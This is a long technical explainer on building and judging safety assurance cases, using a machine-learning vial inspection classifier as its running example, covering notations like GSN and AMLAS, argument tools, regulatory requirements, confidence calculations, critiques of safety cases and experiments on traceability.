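Writing these reasons down is optional in GSN. An author can draw G2 with a single arrow to the test report, and the diagram will be valid but add almost nothing to what the matrix already shows. The undeveloped G3 is more transparent, because readers can see that the argument about cracks is missing and that G1 does not yet have full support.

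The notation also treats support as all or nothing. A SupportedBy link marks the evidence as sufficient, even though a test of 299 vials leaves some chance that the claim is false. Authors can add a small black square, called an "assurance claim point", to refer readers to a separate argument for having confidence in the link. The square does not show how much confidence that argument can provide, which is harder to determine.

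Version 3 of the standard also lets reviewers draw defeaters, which are goals or solutions that challenge part of the argument. A dashed arrow runs from the defeater to that part. For T-31, a reviewer could add the goal "The test tool ignored verdicts recorded as 'accept (late)'", attach a recount of the raw log as evidence, and point the arrow at G4. If the recount showed three missed vials, the company would put a cross over G4, and G2 would lose its support. If it showed none, the company would put the cross over the challenge, and later readers could still see that someone had raised and settled it.

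### Claims-Arguments-Evidence and SACM

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is the other established notation. *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM* (Selviandro, Hawkins and Habli) describes its three main elements: a claim that a reader can judge true or false, an argument that describes the approach to supporting the claim, and a reference to the evidence. CAE also has a "side-warrant", which states why the sub-claims justify the main claim and under what circumstances. In the vial example, the side-warrant would hold the content of J2 and A2.

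The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG), defines which elements an assurance case can contain and how they connect, so that different programs can process the same case. It covers the argument, the evidence items, the terminology and the division of a large case into packages.

In SACM, an author can mark a claim as assumed, defeated, still in need of support or "axiomatic", among other states. Axiomatic means the claim is so obviously true that it needs no argument. A2 is the statement that most needs evidence, so an author who labelled it axiomatic instead of assumed would be telling reviewers not to expect any.

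OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases* directs users to conversion rules for GSN and CAE, and SCSC has published an element-by-element mapping for GSN. But Selviandro and colleagues warn that converting SACM models into GSN or CAE can be complicated and incomplete, because SACM can express more. A company that plans to move its argument between tools should first convert a small diagram and check that the assumptions and challenges are preserved.

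### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN defines the shapes used to diagram an argument, but not the argument's content. For machine learning, the University of York has developed a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage produces specified evidence and comes with a partly completed GSN diagram for that evidence.

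| Stage | Evidence | On the vial line |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the model's role; the safety requirements allocated to the model | Keep vials with glass away from patients, on line 4, with clear vials |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness; results of checking them with experts or simulation | R-12, and the same 99% with an ageing lamp or a wet vial |
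| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; a log of how the team produced the data; results of checking it | Photograph set 5 and test set 4 |
| 4. Learning | A log of design decisions; results of the developers' own tests | Why the team chose version 3.2 over other candidates |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers did not use; a justification of that data | Test report T-31 |
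| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about the equipment; a check of the equipment; integration test plan and results | T-31 repeated on the line's own camera and computer |

Developers are meant to build this evidence as they build the model, and a failure in one stage can send them back to an earlier one. If the classifier failed on wet vials in stage 5, they might revise the robustness requirement in stage 2 and then collect more photographs in stage 3.

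Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a road sign detector. In stage 1, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames within 80 metres of the sign. It must also keep reports of non-existent signs to fewer than 1% of frames and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. In stage 2, they turn all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it locates them.

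A single score can hide a weakness, as accuracy can on the vial line. A detector could miss more signs and still score well if it located the others very precisely. The 95% figure is also ambiguous. If it is an average over all frames, a detector that misses one stop sign in 20 in every frame could still meet it. Paterson and colleagues require a justification that the model's requirements capture the original safety requirements, and a reviewer should read that justification especially closely.

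In Stage 3, developers test the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The example's photographs came from Germany, but the car was meant for British roads, so the developers had to remove signs that do not exist in Britain. They also had too few images of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. A medicines manufacturer could also add synthetic images to its training data, though draft Annex 22 discourages AI-generated images in the test set.

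The data for stage 5 does not have to be balanced or complete, and it should include many difficult but realistic cases. These cases help find faults, but the score on them does not estimate the miss rate in normal operation. The vial manufacturer would need a representative set of defective vials to test the 99% claim and a separate set of difficult ones to find where the classifier fails.

In stage 5, developers can sometimes also prove mathematically that small changes to an image, such as a little fog, will not change the model's answer. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs do not yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses.

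Stage 6 addresses differences between the tested model and the deployed one, which an otherwise sound test report can miss. In the road-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. The developers therefore repeat the verification on the car's own hardware. They also plan how to monitor the model in use and what the system should do if its performance falls below the requirements.

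AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, which includes the vial classifier but not a large language model that writes batch reports. It also covers only the model, so the company needs a wider safety argument for the whole inspection station. If the classifier correctly rejects a vial but the reject gate jams, the vial could still reach a patient. Engineers have applied AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but Paterson and colleagues list basic open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements.

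### Features that matter in an argument tool

A company can draw a GSN diagram in any drawing program, but it goes out of date as soon as someone revises a test report. Dedicated tools link the diagram to the evidence. SCSC's *Tools*, a list last updated in May 2025, describes the main ones, mostly in the vendors' own words, and endorses none of them.

The most useful feature is a link from each solution to the document it cites. NOR-STA, a web-based tool, connects to evidence stores such as SharePoint and Jira, and SafeTbox links arguments to hazard analyses. The link should open a fixed version of the document and warn the user when a newer one exists. If Sn1 always opened the latest version of the T-31 report, someone could change the argument by replacing the report, and no one would have reviewed the change.

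When something changes, the tool should show which claims it could affect. A new version of the T-31 report affects G4 and, through it, G2 and G1. A change to the intended use affects much more, because a context applies to the whole argument beneath it. If the line switched from clear to amber vials, the company would have to reconsider every claim under G1, including those whose evidence had not changed.

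Reviewers also need to see who has examined which parts of the argument, and in which version. According to SCSC's list, NOR-STA keeps a full history of the argument, lets users set a fixed baseline, controls access by role and supports assessment of the argument. These functions, like those of a document-management system, matter because approval of an earlier version is only weak evidence that the current one is acceptable.

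Support for recorded challenges varies more. Socrates, another web-based tool, supports a method called eliminative argumentation, which SCSC regards as equivalent to GSN's notation for challenges. According to SCSC's list, there were no plans for gsn2x, a free program, to support challenges, but the program's documentation, *Syntax in YAML*, now includes counter-goals and counter-solutions. Buyers should therefore check a tool's current version instead of relying on a list.

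Export matters because a safety argument may still be needed after the tool used to build it is no longer maintained. The D-Case Editor appears not to have been updated since 2011. NOR-STA can export arguments as XML, a structured text format that other programs can read, while gsn2x stores the argument as plain text and generates the diagram from it. An exported picture can show an inspector the argument as it stood on one day, but another tool needs a structured file to check the links or continue the work.

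### Patterns and automatic assembly

Many safety arguments have similar structures, so authors reuse those structures. A GSN pattern is an argument with blanks that the author fills in for a particular system, as in "The classifier rejects at least {percentage} of vials with {defect}". SCSC's standard requires a pattern to come with a description of its purpose, the situations it suits and the work that remains after using it.

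For repetitive arguments, the standard also allows a template with a table of data. The vial manufacturer could write the argument for glass particles once and list five defect types in a table, instead of drawing five nearly identical branches. This would save time, but it could also apply a justification to a defect it doesn't fit. J2 depends on the 299 vials being independent. If all the cracked vials came from one dropped tray, J2 would be wrong for cracks while looking just as convincing.

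Software can do much of this assembly. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai describe AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center that fills in patterns, combines the resulting fragments and includes formal proof results. Users can also query the argument, for example to find every claim about glass that still lacks evidence. Denney and Pai have used the tool for unmanned aircraft. They hypothesize that automation saves effort and leads to fewer badly formed arguments.

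Programs can also check the form of an argument. The *Development Notes* of fortiss, a German research institute, explain how the institute turned the sentences of the GSN standard into logical rules that software can apply. A program with such rules could find a loop or a strategy linked directly to a solution, but it could not check whether J2's arithmetic is right or whether A2 is true.

A newer proposal applies similar checks to AI-generated text. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) has a language model draft parts of an argument and a program with fixed rules decide whether they can enter the official record. Every claim must link to evidence from an approved source or be labelled as an assumption for a person to approve. The program also checks for missing steps and direct contradictions, and requires a record of the model and prompt versions, retrieved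 documents and any human edits.

These rules would stop a model from adding a claim with no source. But if the model linked G2 to an approved cleaning record for line 4, the claim could pass because the link would exist and the source would be acceptable. Moghaddam acknowledges that linking a claim to evidence does not guarantee the claim is correct, and supports the design with worked examples instead of a trial.

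### Rechecking an argument when evidence expires

Evidence can stop supporting a claim even if nobody edits the diagram. The model may change, or a challenge test due every week may not have been run for two weeks. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes recalculating the verdict on a claim after every relevant change. The proposed system is for AI tools that look for flaws in software before a company accepts a change to it.

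The system arranges claims in a tree, with tests at the bottom. Before it uses a result, it checks whether the result's scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity match the current situation. It then works up the tree and gives the main claim one of four verdicts: pass, pass with exceptions, fail or inconclusive. Missing or outdated evidence for a required test makes the verdict inconclusive, and the company's policy determines whether work can continue.

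If someone installed version 3.3 of the vial classifier, this system would no longer accept the T-31 report, and the claim that the classifier is safe would become inconclusive. The short program that compares fingerprints before each batch would also detect the mismatch, but the tree would also show which claims had lost their support.

Lupo and colleagues tested the system with 80 stored runs of an AI code auditor on two OpenAI models. When the company's policy changed, the system took at most 1.1 milliseconds to publish a new verdict. Updating 1,000 separate cases took at most 1.62 seconds, under the 5-second limit set beforehand. These times cover only the calculation, not the collection of new evidence. The vial manufacturer would know almost immediately that it needed to repeat T-31, but might spend weeks preparing the defective vials.

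The speed of a verdict also doesn't show whether it is right. The system combines scores as weighted averages, which can hide a poor result on glass just as an overall sensitivity figure can. The main claim could then pass with an exception, unless someone who knows the process had marked the glass test as mandatory.

### Where regulators ask for a safety case

The rules for the vial manufacturer's classifier do not call for such a diagram. Neither draft Annex 11 nor draft Annex 22 lists one among the documents a company should produce. Under FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, a company needs only a reasoned conclusion that the software is acceptable for its use. The manufacturer can still draw a diagram as a convenient way to connect the many separate justifications that draft Annex 22 calls for.

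Some other sectors do ask for a safety case, though none of the texts below requires a diagram.

| Text | Date | Who it covers | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's infusion-pump guidance | December 2014 | Makers of infusion pumps | A safety assurance case in any format | Recommendation |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Current versions from 2018 | Makers and users of health IT in England | A clinical safety case report | Duty to have regard to the standards |
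| ISO/TS 81001-2-1 | 2025 | Makers of health software and devices; healthcare organisations | An assurance case | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| UL 4600 | First edition 2020 | Makers of autonomous vehicles | A safety case in a structured form | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Text approved by a working party in January 2026 | Vehicle manufacturers | A safety case | Binding in countries that apply it, once in force |

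The clearest example from medical devices is FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), which recommends that manufacturers present a safety assurance case when they apply to market a new or changed pump. The case has claims, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence is adequate. FDA recommended this because it had received many reports of pumps that gave too much or too little medicine, or whose software, batteries or alarms failed, and it had traced many of the problems to design.

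FDA does not prescribe a format, but a manufacturer that uses its own format should add a summary to help reviewers navigate it. FDA also recommends reasons for the acceptance criteria and a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which the vial diagram assumes in A1. Traceability has a smaller role, which is to show that every hazardous situation has a control and that the manufacturer has verified each control. FDA reviewers also compare the argument with reports from pumps already in use, so a series of alarm failures in hospitals would discredit a claim about alarms, however well the diagram presents it.

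England's standards cover a much wider range of products. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other care organisations that use them. The standards date from 2009 and require each organisation to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness (NHS England, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*). For systems that it assesses itself, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a hazard log and a Clinical Safety Case Report to show that they comply with DCB0129 (NHS England, *Clinical Safety*). The manufacturer must also share its report with the organisation that deploys the system (Shahidipour, 2026, *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*).

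For now, health and care bodies are legally required only to "have regard to" the standards, which leaves some room to depart from them for good reason, although NHS England calls them mandatory. An amendment in force since July 2025 allows future standards to carry a duty to comply, and another, from February 2026, allows that duty to extend to IT suppliers. Revised versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 will probably include a duty to comply that covers suppliers too.

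The revision is also likely to cover AI, which NHS England accepts the current standards do not adequately address. All 11 of its focus groups in 2025 named AI governance as a gap and wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* page, the public consultation ran until 11 September 2026. The NHS has published supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare, so suppliers already have a method for arguing that a machine-learning product is safe.

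ISO/TS 81001-2-1 is the newest text for health software. ISO (2025) describes it as a framework for developing, interpreting and updating assurance cases, partly to close information gaps between manufacturers and healthcare organisations. It draws on the general standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, which sets out what an assurance case must contain but does not prescribe a notation. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) lists the specification among the active standards for digital health.

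For automated vehicles, UL 4600 goes furthest in centring the assessment on the safety case, which can be presented in GSN or another structured form, including text. The UN regulation similarly calls for manufacturers to argue from evidence that their automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk, without prescribing how to diagram the argument.

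## What theory says about how far records and arguments support a safety claim

A safety case cites records, and a reviewer has to judge how much those records prove. An intact audit trail shows that nobody changed an entry later, but the entry may have been false from the start or have little to do with safety. For test T-31, it helps to separate three statements:

- The log contains no "accept" for any of the 299 vials with glass particles, and nobody has altered it.
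- The classifier rejected all 299 vials.
- The classifier rejects at least 99% of the vials with glass particles that the line will produce.

An audit trail supports the first statement. The tool's failure to notice "accept (late)" shows that a test report can be authentic while the second statement is false. The third statement also depends on how the company chose the vials, and no one can determine that from any log.

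### What a test measured and what the company needs to know

Suppose the manufacturer had collected its 299 defective vials from the human inspectors' reject bins instead of making them defective on purpose, so that the defects were real ones from its own line. A laboratory confirms every label, the developers never see the vials, the classifier rejects them all, and the records of the test are complete and accurate.

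Every vial in the test set contains a particle that an inspector noticed. The defective vials that inspectors missed have left the plant, so the test cannot show whether the classifier would catch them. A classifier that missed the same particles as the inspectors, and no others, would get a perfect score.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and requires a justification for the step between them. It illustrates the need for this with an example from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. This seemed to justify putting armour on the fuselage, but the counts came only from planes that had survived, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting it where the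 returning planes had fewer holes.

They also recommend measuring how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One such measure comes from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good:

weight = log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

A simple calculation can compare two classifiers, a good one with a sensitivity of 0.999 and a bad one with a sensitivity of 0.98. If the 299 vials represent the line's defects, the good classifier has a 74% chance of a perfect score and the bad one a 0.24% chance. A perfect score is therefore about 310 times as likely with the good classifier, which makes it strong evidence. If the vials come from the reject bins, a classifier that shares the inspectors' blind spots is as likely to get a perfect score as one that has none, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the score carries no weight in telling the two apart.

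This also explains what an audit trail contributes. If anyone could edit the log, even a bad classifier would be fairly likely to show a perfect score, so the score would be much weaker evidence. Protecting the log preserves the evidence a test provides, but it can't add any if the test is uninformative.

Repeating the test with another 299 vials from the same bins would add little, because a second perfect score would surprise nobody. Bloomfield and Rushby show that further evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. A set of vials with particles that inspectors had missed would be a much better second test.

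### Deductive steps, inductive steps and defeaters

A step in an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever the statements supporting it are true, and inductive if those statements only make the conclusion more likely. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on using language models to find doubts about safety arguments, describes the arguments in assurance cases as typically inductive.

"The classifier catches glass, cracks and badly seated stoppers, so it is safe for inspecting vials" is an inductive step, because there could be a fourth hazard. It becomes deductive if the author adds that these are all the hazards and that the classifier also handles them in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby call such conditions side-claims.

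*Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced an approach that uses deductive steps wherever possible and permits inductive ones only when necessary, because a gap in an inductive step could hide a safety flaw. Making a step deductive puts the uncertainty into a statement that a reviewer can challenge, but doesn't remove it. For example, the list of hazards may still be incomplete.

Statistical evidence fits this scheme less easily. A perfect score on 299 vials guarantees only that either the sensitivity is at least 99% or the company got a result that had less than a 5% chance, and someone still has to decide whether that is good enough.

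Assurance 2.0 requires the finished argument to be indefeasible, meaning that developers and reviewers have looked for doubts, or defeaters, thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining one would change the decision. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the vial classifier |
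|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | A hospital found glass in a vial that the classifier had accepted |
| Undermining | The evidence | The laboratory mixed up two trays when it labelled the test vials |
| Undercutting | The step between them | All the test vials came from the inspectors' reject bins |

Assurance 2.0 treats a claim as unsupported as soon as someone raises a defeater against it. If the defeater turns out to be right, the company has to change the argument, and possibly the system. If it turns out to be wrong, the claim regains its support and the defeater can stay on record. A claim that loses its support may still be true. For example, mislabelled trays would invalidate the test, but the classifier might still be good.

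The company may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt if it can show that the risk is negligible. It must consider how many such doubts remain, since ten minor ones may be tolerable when a hundred are not. Every known defeater must have one of these outcomes.

The framework doesn't specify how small a risk has to be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) applied it to an argument about AI misuse for cyber attacks and found that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. The rule also covers only the defeaters that someone has thought of. A company could answer forty easy defeaters without noticing where its test vials came from, so a long list of answered defeaters is weak evidence of a thorough search.

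### The arithmetic of confidence

Even an argument with no open defeaters leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the top claim about the classifier requires ten other claims to be true, and the company holds each of them with 95% confidence. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all ten are true should be

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

or 60%. In practice, the claims may not be independent. One badly calibrated microscope could have spoiled the evidence for several of them. If nobody knows how the claims depend on each other, the cautious approach is to add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% come to at most 50%, so confidence is at least

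1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50

This worst case occurs if no two of the ten claims can be false together. Confidence in the top claim rises to 95% if the ten are always either all true or all false. To be sure of 95% confidence in the top claim however the doubts are related, the company would need about 99.5% confidence in each of the ten.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use, because the results are always very low and depend very little on the structure of the argument. The calculations can also give a weaker argument a higher result. If the company deletes one of its ten claims, the product rises from 60% to 63%, even though the argument has lost a necessary part.

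In their new method, the formula depends on how the claims combine. The table shows the results for three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
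| Each supports the same conclusion, but their coverage overlaps completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers give anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula. The average is the riskiest choice for the vial classifier, because the company's top claim requires the classifier to be adequate for glass, cracks and stoppers at once. Confidence that several claims are all true cannot exceed confidence in the weakest one, which is 80% here, yet the average gives 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the average for arguments that cover different hazards, and it makes sense if only one hazard matters in any given situation.

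Multiplying the doubts can instead make the overall confidence too low. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%, for a combined figure of 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the confidence from testing alone, although the analysis did nothing to weaken the test.

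### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study done for NASA, examined twelve earlier methods. Where possible, Graydon and Holloway reproduced an example published by the method's creators, then changed it and checked whether the new result was plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. The other three had no published example they could reproduce or adapt.

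In one counterexample with 21 hazards, the evidence about one hazard is very bad, scoring 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.90 for insufficiency. The method still gives the overall safety claim a sufficiency of 0.765, slightly below the 0.801 it gives when all the evidence is good. Graydon and Holloway then combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The system and the evidence were the same, but the sufficiency of the safety claim fell to 0.079.

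With another method, reducing confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

Graydon and Holloway's most relevant counterexample for document systems concerns a questionnaire for rating the trustworthiness of a hazard log. Its questions cover whether the person who checked the log was independent, whether records show who attended the hazard workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined that two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence compiled and checked the log, one doing each task. An assessor could confidently answer "yes" to every question, because a record of incompetence is information on competence, and the method could then rate the log as highly trustworthy.

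Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods fail because they use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first reject any argument with an unsupported claim, so the one badly supported hazard would stop the assessment before anyone calculated a number. Their method also multiplies the result by confidence in the hazard list. In the second example, this gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%.

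This answers the extreme cases well, but moderate ones are harder. A reviewer might accept a claim about glass with only 70% confidence, and if the other 19 claims are at 95%, the average is still about 94%. Graydon and Holloway also showed that splitting one strong claim into ten can raise an average, from 72.5% to 90.9% in one case. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since each smaller claim would deserve less confidence. That is reasonable, but the formula doesn't make this adjustment, so the assessor has to lower the numbers.

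Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that different people using a scoring method reach similar results, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby instead offer worked examples, and stress that the absolute values mean little. The vial manufacturer could use such a calculation to decide whether to spend its next month on more glass vials or a better hazard analysis, but a result of 91% would not be a good reason to release the classifier.

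### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to asking people to show that a system is safe, because they then look for evidence that it is and interpret unclear evidence in the same direction. Reviewers have this confirmation bias too. Leveson made the case against relying on safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised it in a mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

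This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the classifier misses three of the 299 vials. The team examines those three under a microscope, finds air bubbles rather than glass, removes the vials from the count and records the reason. It doesn't examine the other 296, though some of those may also contain only bubbles, and the classifier got credit for rejecting them. Each correction is accurate and the audit trail is complete, but rechecking only the failures can only improve the score. The same team would probably also write the list of defeaters.

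Leveson argues that without some way to combat this bias, individual arguments will be less effective than prescriptive rules based on past experience. A prescribed hazard analysis starts from how the system could cause harm and gives the team less freedom to choose what to examine. She also doubts that regulators can have enough expertise to judge a different argument for every system.

The size of some safety cases supports her argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, and may check the presentation instead of the argument. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time arguing that a system is safe instead of making it safe,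 and gives the Nimrod aircraft loss as an example.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, consider confirmation bias a credible criticism, although they point out that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth the cost. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. But Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, finds Leveson's claim about accident rates unsubstantiated and contrary to published data, for example from the North Sea.

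The main defence is that companies can arrange challenges to their own safety cases. In the mailing-list discussion, the engineer Matthew Squair (2014) called for "pitiless non-advocate reviews" and suggested turning the case into an argument that the system is unsafe. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, proposes a method meant to counter confirmation bias and the treatment of safety cases as paperwork. Assurance 2.0 has developers raise doubts deliberately for the same reason. For the three missed vials, the company could send all 299 to a second laboratory without revealing which ones the classifier missed.

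Prescriptive rules can create biases too. A contributor to another discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases, but saw one in the use of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The standard allows existing software to be approved for a new use if it is "proven in use", and the contributor considers the requirements for this weak. A company that wants to reuse old software has an incentive to look for documents that satisfy those requirements. This is one engineer's impression, but the mechanism is the same one Leveson describes.

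Her objection remains strong when the design team writes the case after finishing the system and the reviewers only read it. Independent challenge helps only if the challengers have the knowledge, time and freedom to delay the project, but the company often selects and pays them. There is little empirical evidence that recording doubts reduces bias.

She is less convincing if the choice is between a prescribed hazard analysis and a safety case, because a company can do both. Assurance 2.0 depends on hazard analysis. To support the side-claim that the hazard list is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest evidence that someone diligently applied a well-accepted method. The vial manufacturer could have people outside the design team do the analysis first, then build its argument on their findings.

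### Prescribed processes and argued cases for learned components

British regulators adopted safety cases because of problems with prescriptive rules. According to Graydon and Holloway, a UK committee concluded in the 1970s that detailed rules had encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect or soon after. A company that follows a prescribed process has done what the rule-makers thought necessary for the systems they knew, whereas a company that writes a safety case has to explain why its particular system is safe.

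Rules written for conventional software can miss most of what matters in a learned component. For example, a rule might require tests that run every branch of the code. A single photograph can run nearly all of an image classifier's code, because much of that code multiplies and adds stored numbers. The classifier's behaviour depends on those numbers, which came from the training data, so the company could meet the rule and learn almost nothing about how the classifier handles glass particles. Draft Annex 22 avoids this problem by focusing on test data, but no general rule can list every condition on line 4 that might cause this classifier to make errors.

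A safety argument can miss different things. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, and their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems. Nobody understands a large neural network that thoroughly. An argument about the vial classifier will probably have one branch for each type of defect, because people classify defects that way, but the classifier's errors may not follow those categories. It could miss defects of every type when a reflection falls across the neck of the vial, and each branch might still look well supported.

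A lack of understanding also reduces what a test can show. If all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers who already have 95% confidence that a system contains no critical faults can predict about ten times as many further hours without a critical failure. For an aircraft's software, that earlier confidence comes from the design and analysis of the code. Engineers have much less to base it on for a learned classifier, so the argument depends heavily on whether the test vials resemble those on the line.

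That resemblance may not last. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act on learned models, warns that good results under restricted conditions don't establish fitness for wider use. Suppose the plant switches to a washing agent that leaves a faint film on the glass. The prescribed process may have no clause about washing agents, and the safety case may have no defeater about them. The weekly challenge test would also miss the problem if staff had washed its vials in the old agent, so the company should regularly make new challenge vials from current production.

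## Controlled experiments on trace links, diagrams and AI-written arguments

Someone on the vial line has to notice that the washing agent changed but the challenge vials didn't. Trace links and safety-argument diagrams are meant to make gaps like this easier to see. Researchers can test whether they do by giving one group of people the links or the diagram and another group the same material without them, then comparing the results. The evidence from such experiments is fairly good for trace links and thin for diagrams. Most of the evidence on language models concerns models that are now old.

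### Developers with and without trace links

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) asked 71 people to carry out real maintenance tasks on two software projects that others had written. Half of the tasks came with trace links and half without. The participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect whether they could solve the problem, not how well they could program.

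Antony describes the tasks in more detail in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, an article for the tool vendor itemis. Four were bug reports for GanttProject, a project-planning program, and four were changes to iTrust, a web application for medical records. If a task had links, clicking one opened the right file and highlighted the relevant part. The participants completed 461 tasks in all. With links, they took an average of 678 seconds per task and got 74% of the solutions right, compared with 889 seconds and 50% without links.

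Tasks with trace links took 24% less time than tasks without them and produced about one and a half times as many correct solutions. The links are the most likely cause, since the researchers decided which tasks had them. About a quarter of the solutions with links were still not fully correct.

The developers were looking for the code they had to change, and a link is ideal for that. A reviewer of the vial classifier has a harder task, because they can follow the link from requirement R-12 to test T-31 and reach the test report in seconds, but still have to work out where the 299 vials came from. One of Mäder and Egyed's participants sometimes found the links confusing and wanted comments to explain them, which is roughly what a justification in a GSN diagram provides.

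Real links can also be poor. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) cites an analysis of the traceability information that manufacturers sent to FDA with their medical device applications. Almost all of the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links, and links whose level of detail made their purpose hard to see. A company with links like these might not get a 24% saving. A wrong link may be worse than none, because it sends the reader to the wrong test.

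### Inspectors looking for planted faults

Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014), in *Traceability and sysml design slices to support safety inspections*, studied the task of deciding whether a design meets its safety requirements, which is much closer to a safety reviewer's work. The designs were in SysML, a modelling language for engineers. Large SysML models are slow to inspect, so the researchers wrote a program that starts from one safety requirement, follows its trace links, and extracts a "slice" containing only the parts of the design relevant to that requirement.

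Nejati (2015), one of the researchers, describes the experiment's set-up in the talk *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing*. The team planted faults in the structure and behaviour of a design and divided master's students into two groups. One group received only the design, and the other also received the relevant slices. Briand and colleagues found that inspectors with the slices made more correct decisions, were uncertain less often and needed less effort.

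Someone has to create the links before the design can be sliced. In a case study of the same method, the team spent about 40 person-hours building the design models, with 65 links for 30 safety requirements. Slicing then cut the number of operations an inspector had to read by 70% and the number of steps in the activity diagrams by half. That effort seems worthwhile for a design that several people will inspect, probably more than once.

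It is less clear how much slicing would help with a learned component. A slice for R-12 would contain the camera, the lamp, the rejection threshold and the whole neural network, because any of its stored numbers may affect whether it detects glass. The inspector could check the parts around the network more quickly but would learn nothing about the network itself.

In this experiment, certainty rose together with correctness, as it should, but every planted fault was in a design that the students could compare with a written requirement. Slices, like a traceability matrix, cannot reveal a missing requirement, so an inspector who had checked every slice might feel certain without good reason. Professional inspectors might also gain less from slices than these students did, or might use them better.

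### Complete links and fewer defects

*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a study by Rempel and Mäder of medium-sized and large open-source projects. They studied these projects because an experiment with a few tasks can't show what happens over the life of a project. For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with its number of defects. The relationship was statistically significant, and Mäder concludes that traceability improves software quality.

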